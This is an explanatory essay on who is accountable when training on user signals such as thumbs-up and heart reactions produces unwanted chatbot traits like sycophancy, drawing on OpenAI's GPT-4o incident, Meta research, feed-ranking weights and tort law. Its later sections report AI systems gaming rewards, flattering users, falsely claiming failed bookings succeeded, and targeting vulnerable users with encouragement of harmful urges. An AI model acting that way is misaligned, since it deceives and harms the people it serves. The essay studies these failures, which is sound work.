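# Who is accountable for AI behaviours that emerge from objectives set by aggregated user behaviour

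## Training objectives, user signals and kinds of accountability

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. Nobody had asked for flattery, and OpenAI's written guidelines discouraged it.

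Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. It is an example of an emergent trait, a behaviour that training produces though nobody specified it. Accountability for such traits is hard to assign when the training draws on the reactions of many users. Each user who pressed thumbs-up was judging a single reply, the engineers wrote a scoring procedure with no rule about flattery, and the managers who approved the release had encouraging test results. Each of them can blame someone else. Whether that is fair depends partly on how the training works and partly on which of several meanings of "accountable" applies.

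### How a training objective works

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. This makes it fluent but not especially useful. As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), predicting the next word of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. So the developer, the company that trains the system and chooses what to train it for, adds a stage of reinforcement learning.

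OpenAI describes a training cycle in which the model writes responses to a prompt and each response gets a score, called a reward signal. The training software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The training objective is the quantity that this process is set up to increase, usually a weighted mix of several reward signals. OpenAI's mix includes whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

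The choice of weights can change which reply scores higher. In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.60. Someone chose the weights in both cases, though nobody wrote an instruction to flatter.

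People cannot score every response by hand during training, because there are far too many. Developers therefore train a reward model, which predicts how people would react to an output, and use its prediction as a reward signal. Ouyang and colleagues, working at OpenAI, had paid annotators rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model gives each response a number r, and training adjusts these numbers so that they predict the comparisons according to the formula

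P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The predicted chance that an annotator prefers response A is 50% if both responses have the same value of r, and about 88% if A's value is higher by 2. The researchers then trained the language model to maximise r minus a penalty that grew as the model moved further from its starting point.

The penalty exists because a reward model only predicts human judgement, and a system trained hard enough to raise that prediction may find outputs that score well but are not good. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in ways that do not serve the purpose behind it.

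### Annotators with guidelines, users without them

The source of the human judgements affects who can answer for the result. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Even so, the annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that the model reflected the annotators' preferences and, through the instructions, the researchers' own.

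Written instructions can help developers trace an unwanted behaviour to a likely source. The researchers' model hedged too much, sometimes giving a long list of possible answers to a simple question. They suspected that this came partly from their own written instructions, which told annotators to reward "epistemic humility", a readiness to admit uncertainty. Outsiders can trace behaviour in this way only if the developer publishes the details, and publication has been patchy. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values for their models, found information on the hiring, screening and demographics of the 2022 annotators, but nothing further for GPT-4 and later work.

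A user signal is a recorded user action that a developer uses to judge a system's output. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta about training a chatbot on heart reactions, mentions thumbs up and down, whether the user continues the conversation, the tone of the next message and whether the user comes back the next day. Some of these are deliberate ratings, but a user who comes back the next day may not intend the visit as a judgment of the earlier replies.

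Han and colleagues make a respectable argument for using such signals. Expert annotators following predefined guidelines, they argue, may not share everyday users' priorities, in which case a developer who relies on annotators serves the researchers' idea of what people want. User feedback at least comes from the users themselves, but it is sparse, often only a yes or no, and occasionally adversarial, meaning that some users try to distort it. It also comes without reasons, so a thumbs-up may mean that an answer was right, that it was kind, or that it was what the user hoped to hear, and there is no guideline to settle which.

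For this reason a user signal is always a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what is wanted. Han and colleagues state that they do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction directly.

### Recommender systems, engagement and A/B tests

Developers of recommender systems have relied on records of user behaviour for longer than chatbot developers have. These systems choose and order the items each user sees on a video app, a shop or a social network. Developers usually judge them by engagement, meaning how much people use a product, in time, clicks, messages or return visits.

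Companies use A/B tests to find out whether a change raises engagement. They give different versions to randomly chosen users and compare their behaviour. Because users are assigned at random, a difference in behaviour between large groups is good evidence that the version caused it. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a recommender system for videos, gives typical results. Reinforcement learning driven directly by user feedback raised watch time by 0.610% and time spent in the app by 0.299%. Reinforcement learning that used a reward model between the feedback and the training raised them by 0.537% and 0.269%.

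The report's explanation, that a reward model is open to reward hacking whereas user feedback directly reflects "real user preferences", is half right. Removing the reward model removes the errors in its predictions, but not the gap between what people do and what they want. An extra minute of watching counts the same whether the viewer was delighted or merely failed to stop. Ouyang and colleagues noted this gap in 2022, writing that a business customer may want a model that maximises the time users spend on its platform, "which is not necessarily what end-users want."

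User behaviour can also shape a model through A/B tests. Before release, OpenAI tries candidate models on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their usage patterns. Even a developer that kept every user signal out of training could build ten versions of a chatbot and release whichever brought the most people back. User behaviour would then have partly determined the released chatbot's character, through selection instead of training.

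### Four things "accountable" can mean

If a system acquires a harmful trait in one of these ways, calling the developer accountable may mean that the developer caused the trait, is to blame for it, owes an explanation of it, or must pay for the damage or repair it. These claims need different evidence, and some can be true while others are false.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which builds on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's work on the senses of "responsibility", counts as a cause anything that is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Many contributors can meet this test at once. Users' ratings and the decision to train on them were probably both among the causes of GPT-4o's flattery. The AI system can be a cause too, but Porter and colleagues hold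 that it cannot be morally or legally responsible, because it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person. On their view, the search for who is responsible must continue to people and institutions.

Blame requires more than causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions on which most accounts agree: a causal connection to the outcome, an ability to know and consider the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), a paper on the philosophy of criminal law, gives the example of a visitor who breaks a valuable vase. He causes the breakage but is not to blame if a running child crashed into him, or if he opened a door and could not have been expected to know that someone had just put the vase behind it. Developers choose their objectives freely, so the dispute over emergent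 traits is mostly about knowledge. Lack of intent is a weak defence if the developer should have foreseen the trait.

Someone can owe an explanation for harm without being to blame for it. In another of the paper's examples, you come home to find your parked car badly damaged, and a neighbour says that she drove into it. It would be premature to blame her, because her steering may have failed without warning, or she may have swerved to avoid a child. You can still expect her to tell you what happened, and you can fairly criticise her if she shrugs and walks off. She owes you an answer because she did the damage, even if it was an innocent accident, and blame is warranted only if her answer is inadequate. A developer could therefore be blameless for an emergent trait and still owe the public an explanation of it.

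*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper about people who supervise AI agents, requires that a supervisor be able to express their agenda as reasons and not merely as an opaque optimisation target. If we apply that standard to developers, a developer could start by saying that the objective rewarded the model's behaviour, but would also have to explain why they chose that objective and what they expected to happen.

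In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of European government, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens concludes that transparency alone is not enough, because publishing information does not guarantee that any particular body will scrutinise it. A company's blog post about a failed update may be candid and useful, but its readers cannot require the company to answer further questions.

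Liability, or having to pay or repair, is the narrowest of the four claims and the one with the most law behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's warning against relying on it alone, because once someone has been found to blame and to compensate the victim, everyone else may escape responsibility. Accountability in Nissenbaum's sense applies to everyone connected with the outcome.

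### Negligence and strict liability

Most of the relevant law is tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongful or injurious acts and is mainly state law in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) describes two bases of liability that matter here.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that they suffered an injury of a kind the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. Proving causation means showing that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which typically limits liability to injuries the defendant could reasonably have anticipated.

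Strict liability is liability without proof of fault. The leading example is product liability, which makes a commercial seller pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product, however careful the seller was. One justification courts have given is that a business can usually bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than the injured customer.

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and the user falls seriously ill. In a negligence case, the lawyers would argue about the developer's conduct, including what it knew about sycophancy and what tests a careful company would have run. Under strict product liability, they would argue about the chatbot itself, and in particular whether its readiness to agree was a defect. Strict liability is attractive when nobody specified the trait, because claimants don't have to prove fault, but they would still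 have to prove most of the rest of their case, including causation.

An employer may be liable for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, so a user injured by an emergent trait need not always establish whether an engineer or a manager was at fault before suing the company. Courts have been reluctant, however, to allow negligence claims for purely economic loss, such as the savings someone loses on a business plan that a chatbot praised. Porter and colleagues add that liability applies only after an actual harm has occurred. A trait that makes millions of conversations slightly worse might never give any single user a case worth bringing.

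### The question and three kinds of answer

Users supply the data. The developer decides which user actions to record, turns them into a training objective, sets the weights and approves the release. Neither specifies the trait that results. This leaves open who, if anyone, should have to explain such a trait, who should pay for the harm it does, and whether it matters if the developer could have foreseen it.

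Lawmakers, courts and researchers have offered three kinds of accountability. Liability makes a company pay once its system has injured someone. Disclosure rules oblige companies to tell users, regulators or the public what their systems optimise for, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Documentation means developers record their training objectives as they build them, including which user signals they chose and why, so that an outsider could later check how a trait arose.

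## How user behaviour becomes a training objective

Meta has published an unusually full account of how user reactions can change a chatbot. Han and colleagues worked on Meta AI, the company's general assistant, which lets users press and hold a reply to add a heart. They wanted to train the model to earn more hearts while keeping it helpful and safe. Each step required them to make decisions that data on user behaviour could not settle: choosing a user signal, labelling real conversations with it, training a reward model on the labels, combining that reward with two others, and testing the results on live users.

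### Choosing the signal

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as good or bad, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They compared hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down by checking how new users' first-day reactions related to retention, meaning whether those users were still active eight to fourteen days later. Users whose share of hearted replies was ten percentage points higher had 8% better odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% better odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% worse odds. These effects are modest. If half of new users normally stay, 8% better odds means that about 52% do.

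The researchers adjusted for how much people had used the chatbot on the first day, but this correlation still can't show that the replies that earn hearts bring people back. People who like chatbots may simply give more hearts and also return more often. The analysis does show that the company judged a signal by whether it went with "long-term satisfaction", which here meant returning to the chatbot. Nobody trained the model on retention directly, but the company chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, so retention indirectly shaped the objective.

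Other companies check their signals similarly. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a paper on Pinterest's feed, reports that the company's internal analyses found a correlation between its measure of "successful sessions" and both weekly active users and the number of days people were active in the past fortnight. According to Han and colleagues, the choice of signal can be less systematic. They write that it often begins with "vibes" and that developers verify it later by looking at what the trained model does.

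### From hearts to a reward model

Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages get a heart. A reward model trained on raw traffic could be right 99.9% of the time by predicting that no reply would get one, but it would be useless for training. So Han and colleagues built a set of 1 million examples in which they raised the share of hearted replies to 10%. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the chatbot's reply and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none.

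A reply is labelled 0 when the user leaves no heart, perhaps because the reply was bad, but more often because hardly anyone presses the heart at all. Users also usually see only one reply, whereas paid annotators rank several replies to the same prompt. To test the effect of the missing comparison, the researchers took a public dataset of paired judgements, discarded one reply from each pair at random, and trained a reward model on the rest. Its accuracy in picking the better of two replies fell by only 3%. This result is reassuring about the missing comparisons but less so about the missing hearts, because every label in the public dataset came from someone who had made a judgement.

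Given one hearted and one unhearted reply picked at random, the finished reward model scored the hearted one higher about 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it often gave its highest scores to emotional language and farewells. It also sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since users seldom reward a chatbot for turning them down.

The researchers tried to filter out the examples behind this last bias, saw only marginal improvement and left most of the data unchanged, relying on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias. That may have been sensible engineering, but it means they knew that the signal discouraged some proper refusals and counted on the rest of the objective to compensate.

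### Mixing the rewards

Han and colleagues used three reward models during training. One predicted how helpful annotators would find a reply, another detected unsafe replies, and the third predicted hearts. They trained three versions of the chatbot, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was 0 in the version they called baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one.

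In simplified form, the objective is

R = w_h·H + w_s·S + w_u·U,

where H, S and U are a reply's scores for helpfulness, safety and predicted user reaction, and each w is the weight the developer puts on that score.

Suppose a user asks what the chatbot thinks of a short story, and imagine two replies with invented scores. A candid reply has H = 0.8, S = 0.9 and U = 0.1. A flattering reply has H = 0.7, S = 0.9 and U = 0.6. With Meta's weights for helpfulness and safety, the totals are:

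- candid: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1·w_u = 0.83 + 0.1·w_u
- flattering: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6·w_u = 0.76 + 0.6·w_u

Users supplied U by pressing hearts, and the developer chose its weight, w_u. The flattering reply scores higher than the candid one once w_u exceeds 0.14. At the moderate weight of 0.1, the candid reply leads 0.84 to 0.82, but at the aggressive weight of 0.3, it trails 0.86 to 0.94.

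The 0.14 threshold depends on how much flattery reduces helpfulness. If flattery reduced helpfulness by 0.02 instead of 0.1, the flattering reply would win at any weight above 0.028, and the moderate version would flatter too. A developer who picks one weight for millions of different prompts therefore accepts flattery on some of them without knowing which.

The formula gives a fair picture of the trade-off between the rewards, but not of how the training worked. Han and colleagues gave each reward model its own set of prompts: instruction and reasoning tasks for helpfulness, adversarial requests for safety, and prompts from ordinary users for hearts. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one that scored best on the reward for that set. Each reply was therefore scored on only one reward. The trade-off arose in the model as a whole, and the weights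 determined how much of the training effort went to each reward.

Han and colleagues also suggest a design for future work in which hearts would count only if the helpfulness score was already high. In the invented example, requiring H to be at least 0.75 would exclude the flattering reply whatever the value of w_u, though someone would still have to choose that threshold.

### What happened with live users

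The researchers then A/B tested the three versions, with at least a million prompts each. They measured helpfulness and safety separately, on fixed sets of prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
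| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only the differences between reward scores are meaningful. Under the formula that converts those differences into predicted preferences, the gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. That is a real loss, though a user might not notice it in a single conversation.

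The gain in hearts is also small in absolute terms. A 28% rise takes the rate from about 1,000 hearts per million replies to 1,280. For the moderate version, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from under 1% to about 19%. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the researchers treated every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

The training mainly changed the chatbot's manner. It became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and began to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. Meta had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with people coming back, but training on them produced a chatbot that kept trying to end the conversation. At the reported rates, a million replies from the aggressive version would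 bring in 280 more hearts than the baseline and about 21,000 more messages containing "bye". In one conversation, the user typed gibberish and the chatbot said goodbye at every turn.

Han and colleagues found visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. But the moderate version's rate of "bye" had also nearly tripled, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The researchers had to judge where ordinary friendliness stops and reward hacking starts, and they thought the moderate version struck a healthy balance.

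They also complain that the chatbot's behaviour is harder to interpret because the reward signal is "defined by users, not by researchers". Users do define what earns a heart, but the researchers chose to predict hearts, counted no heart as a 0, and decided how much weight all of this should get.

### Ranking formulas in social feeds

Social networks were adding up weighted user reactions long before chatbots existed in their present form, though they use the total to order posts and not to train a model to write. In a typical feed, software predicts how likely a given user is to take each of several actions on a post, then calculates

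score = w_1·P(action 1) + w_2·P(action 2) + …

and puts the posts with the highest scores near the top. Meta's heart reward is the same kind of quantity as one of these terms: a predicted chance of a user action, multiplied by a weight.

Facebook's old weights for user interactions are well documented because internal papers leaked. Metz reported for CNN Business that in late 2017 people were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before, and the company quickly planned a new metric, "meaningful social interactions", which it launched in early 2018. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes the weights from the Wall Street Journal. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment or reshare 30, with further multipliers for the relationship between the people involved. Before those multipliers, four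 significant comments outweighed 100 likes, whether the comments were affectionate or furious.

From 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions, including "angry" as well as "love", five points each, compared with one for a like, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. Facebook reasoned, according to Nieman Lab (2021), that a reaction took an extra step and so showed that a post had made a stronger emotional impression. That is plausible, but people can also react strongly to posts they would rather not see.

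Facebook later changed how it weighted reactions. By September 2020 a reaction was worth between zero and two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents. Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'* adds that "angry" had dropped to zero, while "love" and "sad" were each worth two likes. Facebook would therefore have ranked posts differently even if users had kept pressing the same buttons.

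For current feeds, the best public evidence comes from X, which describes the final score in its "For You" feed as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that a code release in January 2026 named the actions, which ranged from liking and replying to muting, blocking and reporting. X added the working weights on 13 August, according to the Russian journalist Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like").

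*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author went through the code with the help of AI, describes how X's ranking model makes about sixty predictions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post −234. These weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts, so readers who concluded that one report cancels 468 likes were mistaken. If the model predicts a 10% chance that you will like a post, that adds 0.05 to the post's score for you. A predicted chance of 1 in 4,700 that you will report it subtracts about the same amount. The negative weight is so large partly because reports are rare.

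X's engineers also adjust the sum by hand. They multiply a post's score by 0.75 if you don't follow its author. They raise the weight on replies from 5 to 20 for original posts by people who follow you back, if the model's prediction gives reason to expect a reply. These numbers can go out of date quickly. The company, then called Twitter, released an earlier set of weights in 2023 and soon changed the file, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us*.

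Feeds and chatbots differ in two ways that affect how easily a developer can correct a problem. A feed makes predictions about each user, whereas Meta's heart reward model took the conversation as input but no user profile, so the average reaction of many people shaped one chatbot for everybody. An engineer can also change a feed's weights in a configuration file, but changing a weight in a chatbot's training objective has no effect until the developer retrains the model. Until then, the quickest thorough remedy for a behaviour learned from that objective may be to restore an older version.

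### Training on signals and choosing versions by them

OpenAI used its users' reactions both to train the April 2025 version of GPT-4o and to decide whether to release it. At Meta, one reward model could be used for both. Han and colleagues used it to score responses to 10,000 fixed prompts from ten earlier candidate models, none of them trained directly to earn heart reactions. The candidates' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions that Meta had seen when it A/B tested them. The researchers concluded that Meta could block the release of any model that looked likely to lose hearts, provided that it also checked helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They warned that the heart score alone mainly captures a positive tone.

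Another Meta team was more wary of training on user signals, but its stated goal was engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tried five user signals, including hearts, thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and decided that reward models built on them were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning.

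Their reasons concern when people react. Users often ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so a reward model trained on thumbs-up favours long answers over useful questions. Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues linked this to ChatGPT's sycophancy.

The team kept two of the signals, thumbs-up and continuing the conversation, for a smaller role. It generated several replies to real users' prompts, ranked them partly by predictions of these signals, and trained the next version to imitate the best ones. For reinforcement learning, the team used rankings from paid annotators instead of users' reactions, but it asked the annotators to rank replies by how engaging they were, so engagement remained part of the objective.

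The team again relied on user behaviour to test new models. It ran a seven-day A/B test for each, typically with 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the old. It measured engagement breadth, roughly how regularly people used the characters, and engagement depth, how much they used them if they used them at all. Seven of the eight models released after the public launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The team also used an A/B test to compare two reinforcement learning methods, and switched to the one that gave 1.52% more breadth.

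Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, yet engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard on the reward model's predictions, and they now aim to keep that rate below 65%. The fall in engagement revealed the problem. A habit that raised the score and that people also enjoyed, such as well-judged flattery, would have done well in the same test.

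The choice of measure can matter as much as the decision to run a test. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* describes a third variant of its recommender system, which combined a reward model with direct user feedback. This variant raised time in the app slightly more than the reward model alone did, but it raised watch time by only 0.118%, about a fifth as much as the reward model alone. Direct user feedback alone beat both on both measures, but a manager choosing between the other two would pick the combined variant by time in the app and the reward model by watch time. Such measures matter commercially because, as the Knight First Amendment Institute notes, session length, engagement and return visits represent attention that companies can sell to advertisers.

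### Who decides and who supplies the signals

A developer that trains or selects a chatbot on user signals has to settle at least the following:

- which user action to record, and what would make it a good signal (for Meta, partly that it went with retention)
- what it means when a user does nothing, how far to upsample the rare reactions, and whether to remove examples that teach the wrong lesson
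- how much of the conversation the reward model sees, and which of its known errors to put up with
- which other rewards to include, with what weights and on which prompts, and how far the model may drift from its starting point
- which measure decides the live test, how long the test runs and how many users take part
- how much helpfulness to give up for a more popular model, and who can stop a release that users like.

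Users make none of these choices, and those who deliberately react to messages are unlikely to be typical. Only one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the signal comes from people who know about the feature and feel moved to use it. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in recommendations, personal writing and what they call "AI bonding", and that the trained versions gained most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A signal such as continuing the conversation covers far more people, but most of them don't know they are grading anything. Someone who uses Meta AI only to fix spreadsheets and never presses a heart has almost no influence on U, but would still get the more cheerful chatbot.

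## How unwanted traits emerge, and what developers could foresee

Meta's training on heart reactions produced a chatbot that said goodbye too often, which is odd but mostly harmless. Similar training can produce traits that hurt people, because users' reactions mislead developers in fairly predictable ways. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes several of these ways. People like to hear that they are right, especially about their own questions. They rate a reply when they read it, though bad advice may take weeks to do damage. They can't see everything the system did, so they may approve a false report of success as readily as a true one. Some may reward harmful replies on purpose. Users who are desperate or easily led may also approve of replies that most people would reject.

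Apart from saboteurs, nobody involved wants a flattering or deceptive chatbot. Whether they get one depends on which behaviours are rewarded and how strongly the developer optimises the model for that reward.

### Why training amplifies agreement

Language models sometimes agree with users who are wrong, and training on human reactions can make this more common. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method Ouyang and colleagues used, has this effect. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, and compare how often the model endorses that belief before and after training.

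Their analysis assumes that training finds the best possible balance between earning reward and staying close to the starting model. In that case it multiplies the probability of each possible reply by

e^(β·r),

where r is the reply's reward and β measures how hard the developer trains, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose that a model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time, and that every reply endorsing the belief scores one point higher than every reply correcting it. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by about 2.7, which raises the endorsement rate to 40%. With β = 2, the rate rises to 65%. If correcting replies scored one point higher instead, training with β = 1 would cut the rate to 8%.

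Rewards vary both among replies that endorse the false belief and among those that don't. Light training makes endorsement more common if endorsing replies receive higher rewards on average. Heavy training can make it more common even when their average reward is lower, if a few of them receive exceptionally high rewards. A developer who checks only the averages may therefore miss the problem. If the starting model almost never endorses the false belief, training has very little endorsement to amplify.

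The difference in rewards comes from people. If they tend to prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly will reproduce that tendency. A simple majority for agreement is not enough, because a few cases of strong preference for the correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy reflects the preferences themselves, not a failure of the reward model. A developer therefore can't expect to remove it just by predicting users' reactions more accurately.

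To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made sycophancy more common on the prompts where endorsing replies scored higher, and rarer on the rest. A developer could therefore see average sycophancy fall while the model became more sycophantic on about a third of the prompts.

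Training on users' feedback may make a model more sycophantic than training on annotators' ratings, because every heart and thumbs-up in a chatbot comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that a reward model becomes more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. Someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer a reply that repeats it, whereas an independent annotator may know better.

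Developers can counter this by penalising agreement during training. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing the endorsement of false beliefs, and they cite earlier experiments in which such a penalty reduced sycophancy. The main difficulty is detecting agreement, since a reply can endorse a belief through what it leaves out. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn forms of agreement that the detector misses.

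### How flattery affects people

Finding out whether users reward flattery, and whether it harms them, requires experiments on people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began their *Science* study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by measuring how often 11 models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. Across all queries, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

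On statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the average endorsement rate was 47%, counting only replies that took an explicit side. A typical model took a side on only about 1,400 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of all the statements.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set to either affirm or disapprove of their actions. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the affirming chatbot felt about one point more in the right than those who talked to the disapproving one, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants imagined themselves in a written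 dilemma. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of the letters apologised or admitted fault after disapproving replies, compared with 50% after affirming ones.

Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot that had this effect on them. In the live conversations, they rated its replies about half a point higher for quality, trusted it more, and were about 0.6 points more willing to use it again. They often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If users don't recognise flattery, a developer can hardly argue that users chose it. Neither a friendlier tone nor knowing that the advice came from an AI made a difference to participants' judgements of the conflict, although they trusted the advice less than when the same words were attributed to a human.

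The experiments have no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. They therefore measure the difference between the effects of flattery and disapproval, and some of that difference may come from the disapproval. All the participants lived in the United States, and they reported that they intended to return, which doesn't show that they would. The result is still awkward for developers, because the replies that made people less willing to apologise would also have collected more thumbs-ups. None of the companies whose models Cheng and colleagues tested commented directly on the study, according to Fortune (2026).

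The evidence is weaker for people who are already unwell. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, reports research by Moore and colleagues in which chatbots' endorsement of users' delusions was correlated with longer and more engaged conversations. Endorsement may have kept people talking, or people deep in a delusion may have talked more and drawn more endorsement.

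### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

Williams and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if a developer trained a chatbot on users' ratings again and again. They could not ethically or cheaply try it on the public, so they used language models to play the users. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. It faced some 128,000 different opening situations in four settings:

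- In the therapy setting, users describe a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft, and like replies that support it.
- In the booking setting, users ask for a ticket, but the booking tool always fails. They can't see the failure and tend to dislike hearing about it.
- In the advice setting, users are unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. Those who go ahead have a good time, which can raise their ratings of later replies.
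- In the politics setting, users reveal their opinions and like agreement.

In each round, the chatbot talked with the simulated users, and a language model rated its replies on a scale of 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the chatbot on those labels, and repeated the process with the new version. They stopped when the ratings no longer rose.

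Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. The therapy chatbot told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that taking medication from work to sell was a clever plan. The booking chatbot told users that failed bookings had gone through, or asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In the advice setting, the chatbot left out the risks, and many more users took the harmful step. The chatbot had agreed with users about politics from the start, and after training it also agreed with extreme views. Some of these behaviours carried over to other settings; a chatbot trained only in the advice setting also made false claims about bookings. Harmful behaviour increased similarly in larger models from Google's Gemma family.

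In these first experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour. That is plausible for a hidden booking error, but not for therapy, where many people would value a difficult truth. So the researchers mixed two kinds of therapy user. Most were independent and rewarded good advice, while a minority were gullible or overdependent and rewarded encouragement. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else sound advice. That policy earns the highest possible score because it pleases both groups.

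The chatbot was given notes on each user's character, which made the vulnerable ones easy to identify. Williams and colleagues then tried other cues, with half of the users vulnerable. When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, the chatbot learned that users who liked red would reward encouragement and users who liked blue would not. When there were no notes and the conversation revealed little, the chatbot had difficulty telling the two groups apart after one message but did so easily after two. Keeping user profiles out of training, as Meta did with its heart reward model, therefore doesn't rule out this kind of targeting.

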